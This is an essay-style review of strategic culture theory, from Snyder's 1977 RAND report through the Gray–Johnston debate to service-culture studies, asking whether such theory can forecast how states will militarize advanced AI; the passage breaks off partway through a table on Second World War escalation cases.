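# Can strategic culture theory predict how states will militarize advanced AI?

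## What strategic culture is and what a forecast about military AI must say

Strategic culture is the set of beliefs, assumptions and habits about the use of force that members of a security community, usually a state, share and pass on. Scholars of international relations took up the idea in the late 1970s to explain differences in military behaviour that weapons, wealth and geography alone did not seem to explain. They have since applied it to nuclear strategy, alliances and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

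Two states with similar technology and similar enemies may still put AI to different military uses. One might let a drone choose its own target, while the other keeps an officer in charge of every shot. Proponents of strategic culture theory expect such differences and attribute them to what each state's soldiers and officials have long believed about war. If they are right, someone who knew a state's culture well could predict how it will use advanced AI, meaning today's most capable general-purpose models and agents and their likely successors. This is a stronger claim than that culture matters, and specialists have disagreed about it for most of the theory's history.

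### Jack Snyder and the "generic strategist"

Writers have linked war to the character of peoples since Thucydides and Sun Tzu. Hugh, in *Growth and Refinement across the Field of Strategic Culture*, dates the modern term "strategic culture" to 1977, when the political scientist Jack Snyder wrote about Soviet nuclear strategy for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government.

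Analysts at RAND already had reason to doubt that Soviet planners reasoned as Americans did. As the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) recounts, American analysts had projected that the Soviet Union, whose command economy could support vast military spending, was far ahead in building long-range missiles and bombers. But Soviet planners had ordered few and put their effort into shorter-range weapons. James Schlesinger, then at RAND and later US defence secretary, suspected that the German invasion of 1941 had led them to focus on an attack from Western Europe.

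Snyder (1977), in *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, challenged the American idea of limited nuclear war, which assumed that if deterrence failed, both sides would still hold back, choosing targets and weapons that limited the damage. He argued that this assumption conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs, so Soviet leaders might not observe American notions of mutual restraint. They might prefer to limit the damage by their own military action rather than rely on the enemy's cooperation. Much American thinking of the time drew on game theory, which models each side as a player choosing its best reply to the other. Echevarria (2013), in *Strategic Culture*, quotes Snyder's objection that this approach turned opponents into "generic strategists" who were "culture-free and preconception free".

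Snyder defined strategic culture as all the ideas, "conditioned emotional responses" and habits of behaviour concerning nuclear strategy that people in a national community share and learn through teaching or imitation. Snyder distinguished these beliefs from mere policy because they had reached a state of "semipermanence". A new government can reverse a policy much faster than it can change what a generation of officers learned at staff college.

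The 1977 report also gave three caveats: the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous; even deep beliefs might change, though slowly, as technology and other conditions changed; and in a crisis, the temptations and constraints of the moment might affect decisions whatever the doctrine. Because deep beliefs change slowly, a forecaster can reason from them while AI technology changes month by month. But Soviet planners had had nearly three decades to form habits of thought about nuclear weapons, and no armed force has had nearly that long with advanced AI.

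Jeffrey Lantis reviewed the literature for Stone, Twomey and Lavoy's *Comparative Strategic Cultures Workshop* (2005), the record of a meeting that the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency sponsored. He reads Snyder as predicting that the Soviet Union would prefer pre-emptive, offensive force. But Echevarria notes that by 1990 Snyder was complaining that others used strategic culture to predict behaviour and to justify particular defence policies, when it was meant as an alternative to rational-actor models. Echevarria thinks the idea worked best as a warning against mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. That warning is useful but limited, because an analyst who heeds it knows that the standard forecast may be wrong but still has to find a better one.

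### Whose culture?

Snyder's definition refers to a national community, although Stone and colleagues describe the 1977 report as a study of culture in key Soviet organisations. It has remained unclear whether strategic culture belongs to a nation or to organisations within it. For the 2005 workshop, Elizabeth Stone drew a grid to sort the literature. One axis showed where the culture lies, from a single organisation through the nation to the international system. The other showed what it affects, from military doctrine through grand strategy (a state's overall plan for its security) and national interests to the system as a whole. The works were scattered widely across the grid.

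Farrell and Payne, in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Culture*, expect culture to shape military AI at three levels: the armed service, the nation and groups of states. Pilots who run an air force, for example, might resist aircraft that need no pilot. A public and political class with a bad memory of war might balk at any machine that kills without an order. Groups of states can also share a culture, as when allies who train together come to treat the same rules on targeting as normal. These examples are illustrations, not findings.

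Researchers disagree about how the levels fit together. Johnson (2006), in *Strategic Culture*, treats them as nested. National culture forms the setting in which organisations develop their own habits, and a national policy process decides which organisation prevails on a given question. Johnson argues that all of this only partly explains a decision, because leaders also have their own agendas, material capabilities determine what is feasible, and foreign governments help or hinder. An elite can even push through a policy that runs against the national culture, for example because of a crisis or because the old ways have repeatedly failed.

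Christopher Twomey offered the workshop a narrower version that places the culture among military elites. He argued that the Chinese doctrine of People's War distorted Beijing's reading of American intentions and capabilities during the Korean War, and that the misreading contributed to escalation neither side needed. So narrow a claim is appealing because a researcher can name the belief, the people who held it and the judgement it affected, which is seldom possible with claims about "the Chinese" or "the Americans".

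The choice of level matters for forecasting. Suppose an army wants autonomous weapons and the wider public abhors them. A forecaster has to say beforehand which culture will prevail, whereas an analyst explaining the outcome afterwards can credit whichever one did. Johnson, who drew together a set of commissioned case studies, reports a warning from early discussions that the features of culture that matter most may differ from one regime to another. The finished studies helped to show which features tend to matter across regimes, and Johnson proposes four as a baseline: identity, values, norms and the lens through which a state perceives the world. A forecaster can use that list to decide what to examine, but not to determine whether the army or the public will prevail.

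### Four generations of research

Scholars usually divide the literature into generations, each of which defines strategic culture differently. The table follows *Caveat Emptor* (Johnston 2023), a lecture by the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston. He is a leading figure of the third generation, but he lists faults in that generation too.

| Generation | Period | What it took strategic culture to be | Main problem, according to Johnston |
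|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1970s–1980s | Ways of thinking and acting about force that give each nation distinctive dominant beliefs | Counts almost everything as culture, so no evidence can refute it; prone to stereotypes |
| Second | 1980s | Widely available attitudes to violence that leaders use to make force against an enemy look legitimate | Treats culture as a justification for a choice, not an explanation of it |
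| Third | 1990s | Taken-for-granted ideas about what force is for and how well it works, which rank a state's options | Looks mainly at grand strategy; treats culture as a variable, not as context |
| Fourth | 2000s onwards | Shared beliefs about identity that define threats, the military's role and its ways of operating; open to change | Mixes elements of all the others; still focuses on the nation while admitting subcultures |

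The numbering is a convenience, and scholars count differently. Echevarria describes a fourth phase in which politicians adopted the term, as when Javier Solana announced a "strategic culture" for the European Union. In *Culture Clash*, Desch counts three waves, starting with the Second World War.

Each definition implies a different way to use the evidence. For example, a defence ministry might state that humans will always control its weapons. First-generation scholars would read the statement as an expression of the national outlook and a fair guide to conduct. Second-generation scholars would suspect a cover story and look at what the ministry buys. Third-generation scholars would give the statement weight only if it reflected a ranking of options that also shows up in other choices. Fourth-generation scholars would ask who inside the state believes it and whether those people are gaining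 or losing influence. The third generation's ranking comes closest to a forecast because it shows what a state will do when its first choice is unavailable.

### Five things a forecast can be about

Militarizing AI means buying, fielding and using it for military ends, and adopting doctrine and limits to go with it. No single forecast can cover all of this. A claim that some state "will embrace military AI" could come true in a dozen ways, several of them incompatible with each other. We can instead divide the subject into five outcomes that an observer could check.

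1. How soon a state buys military AI, and how much of it. Budgets, contracts and fielding dates settle the matter. "Every army corps will have AI planning software in daily use by the end of 2028" is a forecast of this kind.
2. Which tasks it gives to AI first. Sorting intelligence, scheduling repairs, flying drones and proposing targets all compete for the same engineers, and even a rich state has to start somewhere.
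3. How much decision it delegates to machines. At one end, software offers an officer a list of options. At the other is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Delegation is hard to observe from outside, since a change in settings can alter it overnight.
4. What doctrine and organisation it adopts. A state may write AI into its existing manuals and units, or create new ones. It may use the technology to give junior commanders more freedom, or to let headquarters supervise them more closely.
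5. Which limits it accepts. These include treaties, national rules on human control (the degree to which people understand, supervise and can stop a system's use of force), and plain refusals to buy. A promise to forgo a weapon that the state could not build anyway tells us little.

These five can vary independently. A state might buy early and in bulk, use the software mostly for logistics, delegate almost nothing and sign no treaty. A forecast of "rapid adoption" would then be right about purchases but could be wrong about everything that worries people. There is also no reason to expect culture to affect all five equally. Proponents of strategic culture theory write mainly about beliefs about force, which bear more directly on delegation and limits than on the size of a software budget.

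A forecast based on strategic culture must also describe the culture without relying on the outcome it predicts. NSI (2023), a national security research firm, argues that the concept is useful to analysts only if it predicts some of an organisation's strategic behaviour. It warns that a definition covering all such behaviour, from nuclear postures to military investments, risks being circular, so it includes only traditional, repeated patterns. For AI, this means describing a state's culture from older evidence, such as its wars and earlier weapons, and then basing the forecast on that description. An analyst who infers a "culture of automation" from a state's drone purchases cannot then use that culture to predict the same purchases.

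### Forecasts and after-the-fact explanations

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, made before the event and precise enough to be judged right or wrong. Scholars of strategic culture have produced many explanations after the fact but few forecasts of this kind.

Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, made one of the few attempts at a forecast in a paper for the 2005 workshop. He called Pakistan's behaviour "predictable in many ways". He predicted that Pakistan would not seek parity with India but would do its utmost to balance it. It would look for outside allies without giving up its regional aims, and it would never accept Indian hegemony. This is a persuasive sketch of Pakistani thinking, but it includes no date or quantity, and it is hard to name an event that would have shown it wrong. Khan also drew it from "a mix of realism and strategic culture", realism being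 the school that explains policy by power and threat, so even a clear success would not have shown which of the two was responsible.

The Soviet missiles raise the same difficulty about an outcome already known. Schlesinger attributed the small long-range force to a continental outlook and the memory of 1941. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) also points to the weak Soviet economy, which helped persuade the Kremlin that 200 intercontinental missiles would be a sufficient deterrent in the early 1960s. Both explanations fit. An outcome that rival theories predict equally well is overdetermined and supports none of them over the others.

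With hindsight, the analyst also knows which part of a culture to consult. Johnston finds at least three strands in China: a hyper-militaristic view that conflict is everywhere, a more ordinary concern with sovereignty and national interest, and a liberal internationalist trust in trade and institutions to regulate conflict. An analyst could use the militaristic strand to explain a Chinese decision to field an autonomous weapon, or the internationalist strand to explain a decision to negotiate limits on it, and either explanation might be true. But a forecaster has to know which strand will govern the decision before it happens, and a list of strands does not contain that information.

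Even with a correct account of the culture, a forecaster must still predict the other causes of a state's decisions. If Johnson is right that leaders' agendas, capabilities and foreign pressure all affect a decision, the forecaster needs values for each of them, and nobody has data on a crisis in 2029. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson argued more radically at the workshop that no human science can ever be predictive, because people read what scholars write about them and change. That goes too far, since plenty of human behaviour is regular enough to predict. But his objection applies more strongly to military AI than to most subjects, because general staffs study what their rivals write about them.

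A rule can also predict policy without explaining it. For example, the rule that a state will do next year roughly what it did last year correctly forecasts much of military policy. A cultural theory that predicts continuity will therefore often be right too, so it deserves credit only if it also predicts when continuity will break or where two otherwise similar states will diverge.

Forecasting is still a fair test of strategic culture theory, because advocates of the theory set that test themselves. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Comparative Strategic Cultures Curriculum Project* (2006) lists better prediction among the concept's practical uses. Participants in the 2005 workshop mostly agreed that culture matters but disagreed over whether studying it would ever allow prediction. The organisers concluded that scholars should be much more modest in their claims, and thought that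 narrow studies of particular military organisations had the best chance of making prediction possible.

The main positions differ on where a forecast should start. Gray (1999), in *Strategic culture as context*, treats culture as a setting that helps us understand behaviour, not as a separate cause of it. Johnston wants culture defined separately from behaviour, so that evidence can count against cultural explanations. Scholars of organisational culture look at the routines of an army, navy or air force before those of the nation. A threat model bases its forecast on the dangers a state faces and what its rivals do. A capability model starts from what a state can afford, build and absorb. For example, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) argues that existing powers such as China and the United States stand to gain more from moving first if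 commercial AI proves hard to adapt for war. Desch would keep culture as a possible supplement to realist theories, so its defenders would have to show what it adds.

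## Culture as context or as cause: Colin Gray and Alastair Iain Johnston

Much of the later work on strategic culture starts from a dispute between Colin Gray and Alastair Iain Johnston. Gray, one of the first generation of strategic culture scholars, held that culture is part of everything strategists think and do, so nobody can isolate it and measure its effect. Johnston thinks scholars can define culture narrowly enough to test its effect. If Gray is right, a forecaster can use culture mainly to make sense of what a state does with AI. Johnston's view would let the forecaster include culture alongside threat and capability and check how much it adds to the forecast.

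### Gray's case

In the 1999 article, Gray defined culture as the ideas, attitudes, traditions, habits of mind and "preferred methods of operation" that a security community hands down. Methods of operation are behaviour, so this definition includes some of the conduct that a scholar might want culture to explain. Johnston had already objected to this feature of first-generation work. Gray replied that scholars should fit the definition to the subject, even if that makes theories harder to build. Some analysts still follow him. NSI's proposed 2023 definition, for example, lists "patterned behaviors" alongside beliefs and attitudes.

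Gray argues that every strategic act is partly cultural because the people who decide on it and carry it out grew up in some community, trained in its institutions and learned its assumptions about war. They keep those assumptions when they enter a defence ministry, so even acts that go against the community's usual preferences are partly cultural. A causal test requires the researcher to observe the cause apart from its effect, but on Gray's account culture is already part of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Gray compared a scholar who insists on separating culture from behaviour to a doctor who thinks people have entirely separable bodies and minds.

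This is why he called culture "context", which for him could mean either what surrounds an act or what weaves the act together. Take the example of an air-defence officer deciding whether to let software fire on its own. The service's rules and the country's memory of past wars surround the decision. The officer's own sense of what a responsible officer does is woven into the decision, and no researcher could remove that sense and then observe the same officer deciding without it.

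Gray treated culture as only one of seventeen dimensions of strategy, which also include geography, technology, logistics, chance and the enemy. During the First World War, for example, Britain, traditionally a sea power, raised a huge army to fight on the Continent. Gray thought culture explains why that role felt so alien to the British, but not why they took it on.

It is hard to dispute that all strategists have a culture, but researchers can still measure its effects. Everyone has a diet, and doctors still learn by comparing people whose diets differ. Researchers can similarly compare general staffs that have different beliefs but similar weapons and enemies, to see whether they act differently. Circularity is a more serious problem for Gray's definition, because it counts behaviour as part of the culture that is supposed to explain behaviour. Describing the culture from older conduct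 reduces this problem but does not remove it.

### What Gray expected of prediction

Gray wanted scholars to ask what the behaviour they observe means. He thought governments should not look to cultural scholarship mainly for predictions, because too many things besides culture can trigger behaviour. In the 1980s, for example, American naval strategists looked for a Soviet maritime strategy that matched or countered their own, but the Soviets thought as a land power and treated naval operations as support for campaigns ashore. An analyst who knew this would have understood Soviet naval activity better, but would still not have known where the fleet would go next.

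Despite this modesty, the 1999 article makes some claims that a forecaster could use. One is that people under pressure fall back on what they already know, so their culture shows more when they decide hastily. Another is that a security community will probably do badly at unfamiliar tasks. Gray thought the United States was relatively poor at special operations, despite its skilled troops, because the rest of its armed forces distrusted irregular soldiers and its planners saw little strategic use for them.

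Both claims apply to military AI. Officers with seconds to judge a machine's recommendation may accept or reject it according to habits they formed long before the software arrived. A state may also buy a system that suits a foreign way of fighting and then use it poorly. The claims help predict how, and how well, a state will use AI, but they are much less useful for predicting whether it will buy it.

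In *Out of the Wilderness*, Gray (2006) doubted that his disagreement with Johnston over definitions had "any real significance". His main point was still that we are all "cultural creatures", a phrase he borrowed from the historian Isabel Hull. He also refused to treat culture as an intervening variable, a factor that operates between an event and the response to it. The people who notice the event and decide that it matters have already learned from their culture what to look for.

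The 2006 study is even more doubtful about general theories. Gray compared the search for one with nearly ninety years of work on the causes of war, most of which he considered wasted. He also listed eleven perils of cultural analysis, several of which are reasons why a forecast might fail:

- A traumatic shock, most often a war, can change a culture radically.
- Armed forces borrow foreign ideas when they see that those ideas work.
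- One country can have several military cultures.
- Policy is a bargain among agencies with their own interests and limited budgets, so even a correct account of the national culture may not match the decision.

Yet Gray made a forecast in the same study. The US government had committed to making its armed forces, above all the Army, excellent at irregular warfare. Gray compared the traditional American way of war with the style needed to fight insurgents, found "an almost perfect mismatch", and judged that success was "possible, but unlikely". This is the kind of cultural forecast one might want for AI, but it would be hard to score because he gave no date or measure of success.

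Gray's treatment of Britain shows how loosely the theory connects to outcomes. In 1999, he treated the mass army of 1916–18 as an exception that left Britain's maritime culture intact, and wrote that actions out of character tend to confirm the rule. By 2006, he was calling the twentieth century Britain's "continental century", citing the sixty divisions of the First World War, plans for at least forty more in 1939–40, and decades of Cold War preparation to fight in northern Germany. He now used Britain as an example of a strategic culture that can adapt. Both readings are reasonable, but someone who relied on the maritime tradition in 1913 would have expected a small army and failed to predict one of the largest military commitments in British history.

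The 2006 study still has readers. The National Institute for Public Policy reprinted Gray's text in its journal in 2026.

### Johnston's method

Johnston's method starts with beliefs about force, which the analyst has to describe before looking at what the state does. In his 2023 lecture, Johnston called the core of these beliefs a "central paradigm" and set it out as three questions:

- How frequent is conflict in human affairs?
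- How far are disputes zero-sum, so that one side's gain is the other's loss?
- How well does violence work?

Each answer can range from low to high. A community that answers "high" to all three questions is hyper-militarist, and one that answers "low" to all three is hyper-pacifist. Most real communities presumably fall in between.

The answers imply a ranking of strategies. If they are that war is always likely, that compromise only helps the enemy and that force works, then attack ranks first, defence second and accommodation last. Opposite answers reverse the order. Johnston wants the whole ranking because many cultures might share a first choice. Almost any government would prefer to win without fighting, for instance, so that preference does little to distinguish one culture from another.

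The analyst then looks for the ranking in what members of the community write and say. Johnston suggests several kinds of evidence:

- metaphors, such as the Chinese expression "peace genes";
- historical analogies, such as Munich, Vietnam or China's "century of humiliation";
- statements about cause and effect that people repeat as obvious, such as the maxim that those who want peace should prepare for war;
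- statements about cause and effect that are consistently missing.

The last kind is easy to overlook. If a country's officers wrote for years about autonomous weapons without once considering that an agreement might make their country safer, their silence would be evidence of what they take for granted.

If different texts and different groups of officials produce the same ranking, the analyst has some reason to think a shared culture exists. If they produce several rankings, there may be several cultures or none. Either way, the analyst has to show that the beliefs affect behaviour by comparing the ranking with what the state did and with what a rival explanation would have predicted. Johnston calls it "bad analysis" to assume that a factor explains an outcome without testing it against others.

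A culture can be real and still have little effect on behaviour. Johnston mentions standard operating procedures, domestic opposition, leaders' personalities and the adversary's actions as things that might prevent a state from acting on its beliefs. Gray thinks culture also shapes how officials respond to each of these. Johnston treats a mismatch between the ranking of preferences and the behaviour as evidence against the cultural explanation. This is the main advantage of his approach for forecasting, because forecasters can learn from their errors.

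### The test on Ming China

In *Cultural Realism*, first published in 1995, Johnston (2020) applied this approach to the Ming dynasty's policy towards the Mongols between 1368 and 1644. He asked whether China had a consistent and lasting strategic culture and, if so, how far it had influenced policy.

To identify China's strategic culture, Johnston read the Seven Military Classics, a canon compiled in China in the eleventh century that includes Sunzi's *Art of War*. He used cognitive mapping, which traces the links a writer draws between actions and results, and symbolic analysis, which examines the language a writer uses for concepts such as enemies and legitimate force. He checked whether the texts ranked strategies the same way. He then applied similar techniques to Ming decision-makers and compared their preferences with the dynasty's policies.

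Johnston found two sets of beliefs. In the first, which he called Confucian-Mencian after the philosophers Confucius and Mencius, conflict is avoidable, and good government, moral example and accommodation are preferable to force. In the second, which he called parabellum after the Latin maxim about preparing for war, conflict is a constant feature of relations between states, the stakes are close to zero-sum, and violence is highly effective. He concluded that the parabellum beliefs guided Ming strategy, while the Confucian-Mencian ones were closer to an official ideal.

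The result undercut a popular picture of China as a uniquely peaceful civilisation. Hui, in *Confucian pacifism or Confucian Confusion*, cites it in arguing that writers who describe a pacifist China have used evidence selectively. Hui compares this to representing Western history by Immanuel Kant's essay on perpetual peace. Anyone who had forecast Ming policy from the Confucian texts alone would have expected the Ming to be far more accommodating toward the Mongols than they were.

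But the Ming case does not separate culture from power very well. Leaders with parabellum beliefs should attack when they are strong enough and bargain when they are not. A realist would expect the same of any ruler facing the Mongols, regardless of culture, so either explanation could account for much of the outcome. Johnston replies that the realism was itself cultural, because its roots lay mainly in ideas and only secondarily in the distribution of power. That may be true, but it concerns the origins of Ming behaviour, and a forecaster who ignored it would often have made the same prediction.

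Johnston also concluded that nations may differ less in strategic culture than its proponents suppose. This matters for military AI because people usually use culture to explain why two states will use the same technology differently. If most of the powers that can afford advanced AI hold some version of parabellum beliefs, a correct account of their cultures would predict that they will act alike.

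Stevens (2026), in *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, studies the same seven texts with an approach like Gray's and agrees with Johnston that they are not pacifist. He finds their outlook strategically defensive but tactically offensive, and matches it with a Chinese preference under Communist rule for striking first by surprise with overwhelming force, then withdrawing once the enemy has learned a lesson. This is closer to a forecast about weapons than Johnston's ranking is, because it concerns how China fights as well as whether it does. An analyst could infer that Chinese commanders would value AI that helps them prepare and coordinate an opening strike.

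The weak point is the link between the texts and today's leaders. Stevens notes that Xi Jinping has shown one of the classics on his bookshelf and echoed Sunzi's opening line about the importance of war to the state. But he accepts that nobody can establish whether Chinese leaders draw on these books when making decisions, because the process under Xi is too closed. Johnston could at least compare Ming officials with the classics. An analyst of present-day China has mostly official statements and the behaviour that a forecast is supposed to predict.

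### How much lethal decision would a state delegate to AI?

Johnston devised his questions for grand strategy, but we can try applying them to how far a state lets machines make the decision to kill, which is one outcome a forecast might cover. The table shows what each answer would lead us to expect.

| Belief | If leaders answer "high" | If leaders answer "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of conflict | War may come soon, so field autonomous weapons early and accept some faults | War is rare, so there is time to test the weapons and to negotiate |
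| Zero-sum disputes | A rival will exploit restraint, so avoid limits that it could evade | Both sides can gain from limits, so try to agree on them |
| Efficacy of violence | A fast attack brings results, so waiting for human approval is costly | Force seldom settles a dispute, so waiting costs little |

A state with three "high" answers would rank the use of autonomous weapons in attack first, their use in defence second and negotiated limits last. A state with three "low" answers would reverse the order. So if two states have similar technology and enemies, the one with parabellum beliefs should delegate more. An analyst could test this forecast by recording the answers for twenty states now, from texts that predate military AI, and comparing them with the weapons those states field by 2030.

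But the derivation is incomplete, because all three questions concern relations between states, whereas delegation also depends on relations between commanders and their subordinates, human or machine. Suppose a government expects war, believes in force, and keeps every important decision at the top because it fears its own officers. It may refuse to let a machine choose targets, or it may prefer machines because they would make it less dependent on officers who might join a coup. Its answers to the three questions would be the same in either case, so they can't be used to predict which it will choose.

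Believing that violence works is also different from believing that a particular weapon works. A militarist general who has seen software mistake a bus for a tank may want a human to check every target because the general takes war seriously. A peaceable state might let a computer shoot down incoming missiles, because the task is defensive and humans are too slow for it, but refuse autonomy everywhere else. An observer who counted automated systems would then mistake it for a militarist state.

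A ranking also contains no quantities. It can place more delegation above less without specifying whether "more" means letting a drone finish an attack after losing its radio link or letting it hunt for targets for a week.

A fourth question could be whom leaders trust with the decision to kill. Older evidence bears on it, such as how much freedom an army has given its junior officers and whether it has ever let air-defence systems fire automatically. The answer might predict delegation better than the original three questions do. But it would probably differ between the army and the navy of the same state, and then the prediction would no longer depend mainly on the national ranking.

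### Mirror-imaging and its opposite

Johnston agrees with the first generation that studying strategic culture helps prevent mirror-imaging, partly by making analysts aware of their own unquestioned beliefs. But he warns of an opposite error, "maximum difference imaging", in which the analyst exaggerates how foreign the opponent is and stereotypes the nation.

Stevens thinks the relationship between the United States and China is especially prone to this. Americans often describe the Chinese as masters of deception who plan decades ahead, and Henry Kissinger tied Chinese strategy to the board game Go. Chinese writers often describe Americans as bent on hegemony and themselves as peaceful by nature. Stevens contrasts this claim of peacefulness with a count by China's Academy of Military Sciences, which recorded 3,790 wars in Chinese history.

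The two errors lead to opposite forecasts about AI. An American analyst who mirror-images may assume that Chinese officers worry about unreliable software in the same way American officers do. One who exaggerates cultural differences may assume that Chinese officers have no such worries and will automate whatever they can. Both analysts can sound well informed, and the second may sound more so by quoting Sunzi.

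Johnston advises analysts to allow for more than one strategic culture within a society, to remember that the dominant one can change, and to consider that it may resemble their own. He also advises against national labels. Instead of "Chinese strategic culture is X", an analyst should write that Chinese decision-makers have a culture of type X at a particular time. The second wording is better for forecasting because the analyst has to say who holds the beliefs and look again when those people leave office.

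Gray was more tolerant of stereotypes, arguing in 1999 that strategists cannot avoid generalising about whole peoples and that such generalisations can be accurate enough to use. Many American soldiers entered the Second World War expecting the German army to be rigid, while British soldiers correctly expected it to be tactically flexible. Nelson likewise based his plan at Trafalgar on a sound judgement of the French and Spanish fleets. But the British knew the Germans from fighting them in 1914–18 and 1940–41, and Nelson knew his enemies from long experience at sea. These examples show the value of having fought an opponent more than the value of cultural analysis, and analysts have far less experience of that kind with advanced AI.

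### Culture as the language of justification

Gray and Johnston both assume that culture, if it matters, shapes what officials want or how they see the world. The second generation of strategic culture scholars looks at what officials are able to say. Its best-known member, Bradley Klein, wrote in the 1980s about how American leaders made the projection of military power look legitimate.

China's Confucian tradition fits this view of culture as justification quite well. A National Bureau of Asian Research volume (NBR, 2016) includes the argument that the tradition has fostered a political narrative in which Beijing can present almost any use of force as defensive. Johnston similarly found that Confucian-Mencian beliefs did little to guide Ming strategy. If this is right, an analyst who forecasts a state's conduct from its most prominent moral language will often be wrong, and will tend to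 expect too much restraint.

Lock, in *Refining Strategic Culture*, develops Klein's idea further. Groups, not individuals, wage war, and their members need shared symbols and arguments to persuade each other to act together. Lock therefore treats strategic culture as a set of rules about what people can meaningfully say about force. These rules serve leaders but also limit them, because a policy is hard to adopt if nobody can defend it in acceptable terms. The rules also change, since people can argue about what a word such as "defence" covers.

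Lock finds the same gap in both older positions. Johnston treats culture as a cause of behaviour but hardly explains where the culture came from or how officials acquire it. Gray accepts that people "make culture" but then relies on national traits that seem to persist by themselves. Lock wants scholars to study how soldiers and politicians reproduce a culture each time they argue about strategy. Klein had gone further and argued that military practice helps create the identity of the state, so that patrolling a frontier helps make it a frontier.

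On this view, a forecaster might predict how a government will justify an AI weapon more reliably than whether it will buy one. A government that has promised for years that no machine will decide to kill cannot easily abandon that promise in public. If it wants the weapon anyway, it will probably describe the software as assisting a human, or redefine the decision to kill as one a person makes when launching the mission. A forecaster who knows the country's political language could anticipate these moves.

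It is harder to predict when the language will stop a purchase. It constrains a government only if someone, perhaps a parliament, a court or a coalition partner, can punish that government for breaking its word. If two governments make the same promise about human control, the one that faces an independent parliament has more reason to keep it. The forecast therefore depends as much on institutions as on culture.

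### Attempts to reconcile the two sides

At the end of the 1999 article, Gray conceded that scholars could solve the problem by restricting culture to ideas and then testing its influence on behaviour. He thought this contradicted experience, but he still urged readers to look for a "creative accommodation" between his approach and Johnston's.

In *What is the context?*, Poore (2003) found Gray's position inconsistent. Gray claimed that no behaviour lies outside culture, but he also wrote that geography or an enemy can prevent people from acting on their cultural preferences. If those factors operate outside culture, then culture is one variable among several. Gray's claim that people rely more on cultural instinct under pressure raises a similar problem, because it implies that they act more culturally at some times than at others. Poore reports that Johnston used this inconsistency against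 Gray in a reply later in 1999. If behaviour can depart from culture, something else may explain it, and finding out what does requires a test.

Poore drew the opposite conclusion. He proposed that culture is "context all the way down", so material facts affect strategy only through the meaning people give them. One army may see a mountain range as a barrier and another may see it as a refuge. He accepted that this makes the theory a tautology, and advised scholars to describe particular cases in detail instead of looking for causes. He also doubted that Johnston could measure cultures or explain why one becomes dominant. Poore noted that Johnston's views had changed as well. The Ming book set culture against a model in which states maximise their material power, but in a later chapter Johnston doubted that anyone could separate ideas from material factors so cleanly, and compared rival sets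 of ideas instead.

Poore's version is more consistent than Gray's, but it is less useful to a forecaster. A state without advanced chips cannot train the largest AI models at home, whatever its officials think the shortage means. Their beliefs may affect how they respond, for example by smuggling chips, building factories or making do with smaller models. But saying that a state with one culture would smuggle chips and a state with another would build factories is a causal claim, and the obvious way to check it is to compare states facing similar shortages, much as Johnston recommends.

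Alan Bloomfield proposed a different compromise in 2012. He thought existing models could not explain why states change course because they made strategic cultures look too coherent or too continuous. In his account, a state has one strategic culture containing several competing subcultures. Each subculture has its own view of who the state's friends and enemies are, and whichever is dominant affects how officials interpret material facts such as geography, relative power and new technology. This keeps Gray's point that people see the material world through culture and allows the variation Johnston needs for a test.

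It also gives the forecaster a more manageable task. The analyst can identify the groups that disagree about a decision on AI and estimate which will control it, rather than deriving the decision from the whole of a nation's history. Promotions, budgets and elections all provide evidence, some of it public before the decision is made. The estimate may still be wrong, and much of the prediction will depend on ordinary politics. But if the analyst names the leading group in advance, the forecast can at least be checked against events.

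## The view that armed services, not nations, have the cultures that matter

In most countries, the army, navy and air force are among the groups that disagree about military AI. Each has its own schools, budget and promotion boards. Some scholars think a service's culture predicts its weapons and doctrine better than national culture does. Christopher Twomey considers their work the stronger part of the literature.

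### Why a service's beliefs might be more uniform

Armed services shape their membership more than nations do. They recruit young adults, train them for years, and promote some and dismiss others. Kier (1996), in *The Culture of National Security*, argues that few institutions put as much effort into assimilating their members, through ceremony, tradition and a common language. Assimilation can displace what recruits learned in civilian society, so Kier treats a military organisation's culture as separate from national character. She also rejects the idea of a "military mind" that all armed forces share.

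Promotions reinforce the training. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, notes that organisations promote people who follow the prevailing norms and give little authority to those who don't. Hugh Trenchard, who led Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) after the First World War, thought that bombing did twenty times as much harm to morale as to property. He was known for keeping only officers who agreed with him, and the new service founded colleges that taught the same doctrine. Spending has a similar effect, because a service funds and practises the methods it favours, which then work better than the neglected ones and seem to confirm the original belief.

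Earlier theorists of military organisations had expected much less variety, because they assumed that all armed forces want more money, more independence and less uncertainty, and would therefore all prefer offensive doctrines. Legro and Kier borrowed a different idea from business research. Scholars in that field had asked why Japanese firms outperformed Western firms with similar formal structures, and many concluded that employees' beliefs explained the difference.

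Service culture is also easier to study than national culture. Kier recommends reading academy curricula, training manuals, military journals and internal correspondence, and looking for ideas that officers treat as taboo. Much of this material exists before a service buys a new weapon, which helps an analyst avoid inferring the culture from the purchase it is supposed to explain.

A service can be united in its beliefs and still have little influence. But Legro thinks services have unusual influence in wartime because they have a near-monopoly on expertise, outsiders struggle to understand their operations, and there is little time to change existing plans. Political leaders therefore tend to choose among the options a service has already prepared.

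### Submarines, bombers and gas in the Second World War

Between the world wars, governments singled out three kinds of warfare as illegitimate: submarine attacks on merchant and passenger ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. Britain and Germany both entered the Second World War wanting to observe limits on all three. The limits on submarines soon collapsed and those on bombing collapsed in 1940, but neither country used gas against the other. Accidents and unauthorised attacks occurred in all three areas, and Legro asks why only some of them led to escalation. He compares four theories:

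- Friction, Carl von Clausewitz's term for the confusion of war, makes accidents random and most likely when fighting is intense and information is poor.
- The security dilemma is the problem that one state's precautions frighten another. It makes escalation likely when striking first brings a large advantage.
- Traditional organisation theory expects escalation wherever a service has routines for using a weapon.
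- Organisational culture makes escalation likely only where a weapon fits the service's beliefs about how to fight.

The table gives the prediction that Legro assigns to each theory. "Yes" means an accidental attack or an escalation.

| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Traditional organisation theory | Service culture | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British submarine sinks the *Oxley* | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
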